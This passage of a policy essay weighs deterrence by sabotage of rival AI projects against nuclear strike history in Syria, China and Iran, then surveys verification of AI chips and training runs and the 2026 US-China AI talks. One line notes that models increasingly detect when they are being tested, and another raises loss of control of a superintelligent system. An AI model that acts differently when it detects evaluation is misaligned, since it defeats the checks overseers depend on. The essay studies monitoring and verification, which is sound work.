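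Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018. Syria denied that it had lost a reactor, bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Israel's silence probably made it easier for Syria's leaders to avoid a war. This is the most encouraging case here for MAIM because a state found a hidden project in time and stopped it without a wider conflict. But the program depended on one building, and Syria was much weaker than Israel.

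When China was preparing its first nuclear test, President John F. Kennedy seriously considered stopping it by force. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and using tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy's envoy sounded out Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

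American intelligence, like B in the earlier example, knew that China's nuclear project existed, what it was for and where its test site was, but misjudged how much time was left because it was watching the wrong technical route. In August 1964, analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year, because they didn't think it had enough plutonium. China tested one on October 16, using enriched uranium from a plant whose progress the analysts had underestimated.

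The decision not to attack turned out better than many American officials had feared. China didn't use its bomb, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. But this is only one outcome, and Johnson's advisers could not have known that relations would improve.

### Iran's enrichment sites and the missing uranium

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Iran secretly began developing centrifuges for enrichment in 1985. An exiled opposition group revealed its plant at Natanz in 2002, and a second plant, at Fordow near Qom, became public in 2009. For years afterward, Iran enriched uranium at both sites under IAEA inspection. Meanwhile, Israel and the United States damaged Iranian centrifuges with cyberattacks, and Israel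 killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. On June 22 the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. American officials later said the attacks had set the program back by about two years, while a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated a few months.

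IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes the uranium stockpile that outsiders then lost track of. When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The IAEA considers about 42 kilograms enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so the stockpile could supply about ten. On July 2, 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran ended that agreement in November. By June 2026 the agency could no longer give the stockpile's size or location, although commercial satellite images had shown regular traffic outside the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it.

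The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. President Donald Trump said that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. But in written testimony that March, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes (Time, 2026). At the hearing itself, she said Iran was trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026). Poor information was not the war's only cause, since its stated aims included a change of government. But inspectors were shut out, so nobody could settle the nuclear question by direct observation.

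Inspectors have since returned to the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, but not to the bombed sites. In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China are likely to block any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran has offered to resume inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that on November 13 the agency still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

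The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, considers the tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, a potential site for rebuilding anything from centrifuge production to enrichment. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

### Do strikes drive programs into hiding?

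Iraq hid its program after a strike, and Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed sites, although there is no public proof that it is enriching uranium in secret. Syria is not known to have built another reactor. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has barely started may find it too expensive to begin again, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and its officials have a greater stake in doing so. She also warned that a strike can make the outside world feel safe while the program continues in secret.

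The United States and China both have the engineers and knowledge to rebuild their AI programs after a strike, so neither is likely to respond as Syria did.

Even if a strike ends one state's weapons program, other states can learn from it and make their own programs harder to find. Reiter observes that after Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, North Korea and Iran, as well as Iraq, dispersed and concealed their nuclear facilities.

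### What the famous cases leave out

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use the bomb or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fuhrmann's later survey gives more weight to the downsides of attacking, which he thinks helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

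Most of the attacks took place during wars that had already begun. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two in peacetime since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Fuhrmann describes seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered striking the other but held back. India, for example, called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute in the 1980s. Two strikes in nine cases suggest that governments usually hold back, and the true proportion of strikes may be lower because some abandoned plans are probably still secret.

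Counts like these make poor forecasts. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites a year later. This fits their theory that violent conflict makes such attacks more likely, but it also shows that a reassuring record can quickly become outdated.

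It is even harder to count how often states detect hidden programs, because the programs nobody found are missing from the record. Suppose historians know of ten secret programs, all of them detected. The detection rate was 100% if those were the only ones, but 50% if another ten stayed secret. The historical record would look the same in both cases. A state can also finish building weapons in secret. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president told the world in 1993, although other governments had long suspected a program.

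Cases in which spies exposed a weapons program early get less attention than failures, so a list dominated by Iraq would make spies look less useful than they are. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States. Washington used his information to make Taiwan shut down its weapons work, without a strike or a public crisis.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

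The historical programs moved slowly, which gave rivals many chances to notice them.

| Program | Secret work began | Outsiders learned what it was | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons under Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | A defector |
| Iranian centrifuges | 1985 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after a lost war |
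| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside |

The dates in the third column are approximate, since governments often had suspicions earlier. Even so, discovery took years in every case, and B in the earlier example has only eight months to discover A's project. Adjusting for the length of the project doesn't help B. Israel identified Syria's reactor after about six years and destroyed it half a year later, when it was close to operating. If B discovered A's eleven-month project at the same relative stage, it would have less than a month left, and it needs three to prepare.

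Nuclear work also leaves physical traces that AI work doesn't. After Syria cleared the site at al-Kibar, IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium in the soil. A data center is easier to spot from above than a centrifuge hall in a tunnel, but it leaves no residue to show what its chips computed. In this respect, AI resembles biological weapons more than nuclear ones, because the same equipment can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes.

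Civilian status has not protected facilities in the past. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful use, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the power plant that a West German company had been building at Bushehr. But nobody depended on either facility yet, whereas a large data center may serve millions of people and businesses, some of them in the attacker's own country. That should make governments more reluctant to bomb a data center.

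The programs in the table belonged to governments, which could say nothing about them for years. AI companies disclose much more, so a rival may find ordinary AI development easier to follow than a weapons program, at least until a government takes over a project and stops the announcements. We can learn little about that transition from history.

AI models are also easier to save from an attack than nuclear material. Iran may have moved some of its uranium before or after the strikes, but it couldn't make more by copying what it had. A developer can copy a model's weights onto a few drives and send them to several places. The weights need chips to run on, just as 60% enriched uranium needs centrifuges to become weapons-grade. Bombing data centers could therefore still cause a serious delay, but it would be unlikely to destroy the model.

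The largest difference is that the United States and China have nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when their programs were struck. Fuhrmann found that governments have occasionally considered attacking a nuclear-armed state's facilities, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. The only attempt he describes was during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed. The countries without nuclear weapons whose facilities were attacked were also all non-democracies, so a Chinese strike on American data centers would have no close precedent. The record offers much less guidance about covert sabotage, which a government may never admit to.

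Three months after the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts against that program, and the case partly supports their argument. The strikes wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, and Iran has not tested a bomb. Since MAIM has to work only for some years, a series of delays might be enough.

But Iran had kept enriching uranium through years of threats and sabotage, so its rivals were disrupting the program more than deterring Iran. They also had inspectors inside the main plants at the start, and lost most of that access when they attacked. No state has inspectors in a rival's AI projects. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran responded to renewed American and Israeli attacks in 2026 by striking American allies and blocking shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. By November the war had cost the United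 States an estimated $48.3 billion in military spending. A state that bombed Chinese or American data centers would have to expect retaliation from a much stronger country than Iran.

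## Whether verification and openness can restore observation

Until the bombing of June 2025, inspectors could estimate Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to within about ten kilograms. No government knows a rival's stock of AI chips with comparable precision, but several researchers have worked out how inspectors might measure it. Verification means agreed measures by which states check one another's declarations. Through it, state B could learn much of what MAIM requires it to know about state A's projects: where they are, what they are for and how advanced they are.

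### Counting chips and checking their work

A basic measure is a register of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version in which inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

Chips could also report their own positions. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometers away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. If A extracted the key, another computer near the server could reply while the real chip was running elsewhere, so this method probably requires chips that are harder to tamper with than today's.

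Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can work for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator logs every job, and if honest entries account for nearly all those hours, there is no time left for a secret training run. To test the log, inspectors pick jobs at random and run parts of them again on a separate cluster that both states trust not to leak the code. If a fraction $f$ of the entries is false and the inspectors rerun $n$ of them, their chance of catching at least one is

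$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

When 5% of the entries are false, 60 reruns give a 95% chance. When 1% are false, it takes about 300.

A could also cheat without making a false entry. It could declare a deliberately slow program, run a faster version that gives the same results, and use the spare computing time for something else. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how efficiently the program could run and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

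To judge A's progress, inspectors could test its newest model in a sealed computing environment that runs only code both states have approved. They would need proof that A had handed over the right model. They would also need better tests, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### Six layers of verification

A 2025 scheme by Baker and colleagues combines technical measures like these with older methods that rely on people. It covers rules on any activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Each of its six layers could eventually verify compliance without the others.

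| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | A state may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
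| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and inspectors rerun samples | Inspectors probably need separate clusters that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
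| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations of every kind | The method is adversarial, and other countries can't easily check the findings |

The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Among other things, engineers would have to detect hidden flaws in chip designs and build server enclosures that reveal tampering. Satellite images, which are central to the case for MAIM, are only a supplement in the scheme.

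States could start using the three personnel layers much sooner. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 500 people know, B has a 63% chance of hearing from at least one of them that year. If only 50 know, the chance is below 10%.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Counting chips is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Scher therefore asked how inspectors could enforce limits on AI research itself and listed 28 possible mechanisms.

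Eight of the mechanisms deal with covert projects, starting with whistleblowers. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret government program might need protection more than money, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Other ideas include search warrants from an international judge and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project.

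Twelve mechanisms apply to organizations that have declared themselves. For example, an AI system could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the code contains forbidden research. Auditors could work inside the company full time, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Five mechanisms apply to declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spread.

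One of the chip mechanisms, reviewing the code for every large training run, would make a secret laboratory less useful. If A discovered a better training method on a few hidden chips and then used it for a huge run at a known data center, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method in the code. They would not see it if A had enough hidden chips for the large run too.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and it will get worse as AI systems replace the human researchers who might talk. If just five people know about a project, B's chance of hearing from a whistleblower falls to about 1% a year.

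Whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to set up, but most methods of checking what chips are doing need further development. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That estimate is speculative, and a ban would do little to discourage scientists whose own government had ordered them to break it.

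### Inspections on request

An agreement could also let B demand an inspection of a suspicious building. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state is not allowed to refuse. Scher notes that no member has used this right.

Such inspections could prevent mistaken attacks even if they weren't very good. In the earlier example, after a warning, B saw a 15.6% chance that a site hid a dangerous project, which was above its 12.5% threshold for a strike. Suppose inspectors would recognize a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless site 1% of the time. If they found nothing, B's estimate would fall to about 2%. Even if A could stall long enough to hide a real project half the time, a clean report would lower the estimate to about 8.5%, still below the threshold.

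A refusal is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat a refusal as a violation in itself, but without a treaty, an innocent government might refuse in order to protect its secrets. If guilty governments refused 90% of the time and innocent ones 40%, a refusal would raise B's suspicion to 29%, and B would then attack a site that was still probably harmless.

### Why a state may refuse

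Rivals could save a great deal by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this mainly to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack it. Iraq had reason to worry about this in the 1990s. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

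Let $t_B$ be the least access that would reassure B, and $t_A$ the most that A can safely allow. They can agree only if

$$t_B \le t_A.$$

Information that proves restraint in AI is also valuable to an attacker or a thief. The addresses of A's data centers give an attacker a list of targets, and its training code could save a competitor years of research. A chip register would create a further problem for China, which would have to declare smuggled chips and might expose the people who supplied them.

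In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so B would have to examine A's systems closely to tell them apart, which raises $t_B$. AI also runs through the whole economy and the armed forces, so a close examination would reveal much more than whether A was complying. This lowers $t_A$. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it is confined to a small part of the economy and the armed forces, so an IAEA inspector at a power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

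The scheme by Baker and colleagues is partly meant to escape this trade-off. If a sealed device reads the traffic between A's chips and reports only whether it matches the declared work, B can learn that A is complying without learning how A trains its models. This would raise $t_A$ while giving B what it needs. Vaynman and Volpe mention technical solutions only briefly, so the dead zone may be less permanent than they suggest. But escaping it would take devices that two hostile governments both trust, and many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet.

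Inspectors who install a verification device learn the building's address, even if the device itself works perfectly. That hardly matters for a giant campus that already appears in commercial satellite images, but it matters much more for a small site protected mainly by its secret location. States would probably be most willing to declare the data centers their rivals can already see, where those rivals need the least help.

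Vaynman and Volpe would rather keep military AI recognizable than control AI in general. Their example is long-range rockets. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could likewise require military AI to use separate hardware or carry a technical marker. Companies might join to gain access to valuable markets.

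This might help B identify autonomous weapons, but it would do little to reveal a secret breakout. In that case, B fears a general-purpose model in an ordinary data center, which might have no military marker until A decided to use it. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs will remain fairly visible because companies will make them, an assumption that would not hold for a secret state project.

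### Security that is neither too strong nor too weak

MAIM involves a similar conflict even without inspectors, since A's laboratories have to keep out terrorists and other criminals but let B in. This is possible only while states are much better at breaking in than criminals are. If criminals could defeat any security rated below 40 on some scale, and B's spies anything below 80, A could aim for 60. If AI tools then raised the criminals' ability to 75, A would have to stay between 75 and 80 without being able to measure either limit precisely. A would also expose its laboratories to every other state with spies as good as B's.

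Inspections could resolve half of this conflict. If inspectors told B what it needed to know, A could protect its models as well as it liked. But strong security would still leave B more dependent on missiles to stop a dangerous project, though inspectors could provide better evidence before anyone fired them.

Some verification devices might also be able to shut chips down, which would give states an alternative to sabotage. Baker and colleagues urge caution about devices that do both, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Without that requirement, a state that accepted these devices would be giving its rival the ability to shut down its AI industry.

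### Whether the threat of sabotage leads to inspections

MAIM's proponents answer that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspection. If A can't race without being attacked, it gives up less by letting inspectors confirm that it isn't racing, and it gains some protection from mistaken attacks.

Suppose A is not racing but cannot prove it. There is a 20% chance that B will sabotage one of A's harmless projects this year, and A would lose 5 if that happened, so its average loss is 1. Hiding its data centers would reduce the chance to 8% but add a loss of 0.3, for a total of 0.7. Inspections would reduce the chance to 4%, for an average loss of 0.2, plus whatever A loses by revealing its secrets. A will choose inspections only if that additional loss is less than 0.5.

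If the inspectors' information made any attack three times as damaging, the expected loss from sabotage under inspection would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A would then accept inspectors only if its secrets were worth less than 0.1.

The threat does make inspections more attractive, as the proponents say, but it also makes hiding more attractive, and A will choose whichever leaves it better off. Better verification devices would favor inspections by protecting A's secrets. Better intelligence would also favor them, because hiding would then protect A less.

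B's threat must also come with a credible promise not to attack if A passes inspection, because otherwise A gains little by cooperating. Iran's experience is discouraging, since Israel began bombing on the morning inspectors were due to visit a newly declared plant. A state planning a breakout, however, might welcome inspectors at its declared sites as cover for hidden ones, as Iraq did in the 1980s.

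States might accept inspections for other reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near-disaster, could quickly create the political will, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for arms control. They also suggest the United States could check how foreign buyers use its advanced chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. China would then have something to lose by expelling the inspectors. This fits Mueller's advice, in the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe's chapter, that rewards tend to work best when they last only as long as the other side behaves well.

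### Strategies that depend less on watching

Some strategists want to make states less dependent on discovering a rival's project in time. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.
- The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programs and emerging dangers.
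- It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- It protects its AI industry and society as a whole, for instance by strengthening cybersecurity and preparing essential services to work through disruption.

Mazarr acknowledges that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. A missile strike would be an obvious breach, but A might mistake covert sabotage for a hardware fault, so the promise depends partly on A's ability to trace attacks. Mueller considers this ability worth having under any strategy because it helps a state identify an attacker without threatening anyone.

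The "AGI Rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026 aims to avoid disaster and keep the United States' long-term options open, however AI develops. It likewise tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related argument, comparing the competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages that harm well could gain an advantage over its rivals.

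The strike threshold shows how resilience could reduce the danger of poor information. In the original example, B would lose 100 if A's project succeeded, and it would attack at a suspicion of 12.5%. If better defenses reduced that loss to 50, the threshold would rise to

$$\frac{10}{0.8 \times 50} = 25\%,$$

and the warning that left B with a 15.6% suspicion would no longer justify a strike. B would still want to know what A was doing, and Mazarr expects intelligence on AI to become more important than reporting on rival armed forces. But if B overestimated A, it would be more likely to spend too much on defense than to start a war.

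Resilience doesn't stop a dangerous project. Mazarr's strategy is persuasive if AI advances in many small steps, because defenders would have time to adapt. But if A could gain an overwhelming advantage within weeks, or lost control of a superintelligent system, a stronger power grid and backup data centers might not protect B.

Hiding data centers, as Mazarr suggests, would make verification harder, but states could rely on spare capacity and stronger buildings instead. If A had enough well-protected data centers, it could declare them all and still expect to survive an attack.

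### The current talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect may encourage the United States to attend, but it also gives China a reason to share little.

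On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). But the talks left out American restrictions on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), so they did not address the trade of chips for inspections that Baker and colleagues had suggested.

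After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages don't mention inspections, chip registers or access to data centers. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

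Much about the channel is still undecided or unpublished. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. As of November 17, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the United States to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems, which could be a step toward verification, but China's public summary did not list that topic.

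Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Even if both countries keep that promise, neither will learn from it whether the other has a secret project.

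The incident channel could still prevent some conflicts. If one of A's AI systems accidentally broke into a network in B's territory, A could explain before B took it for an attack. B could also use the channel to ask about a suspicious data center. But A would probably say it was harmless whether or not that was true, and B would have no right to inspect it.
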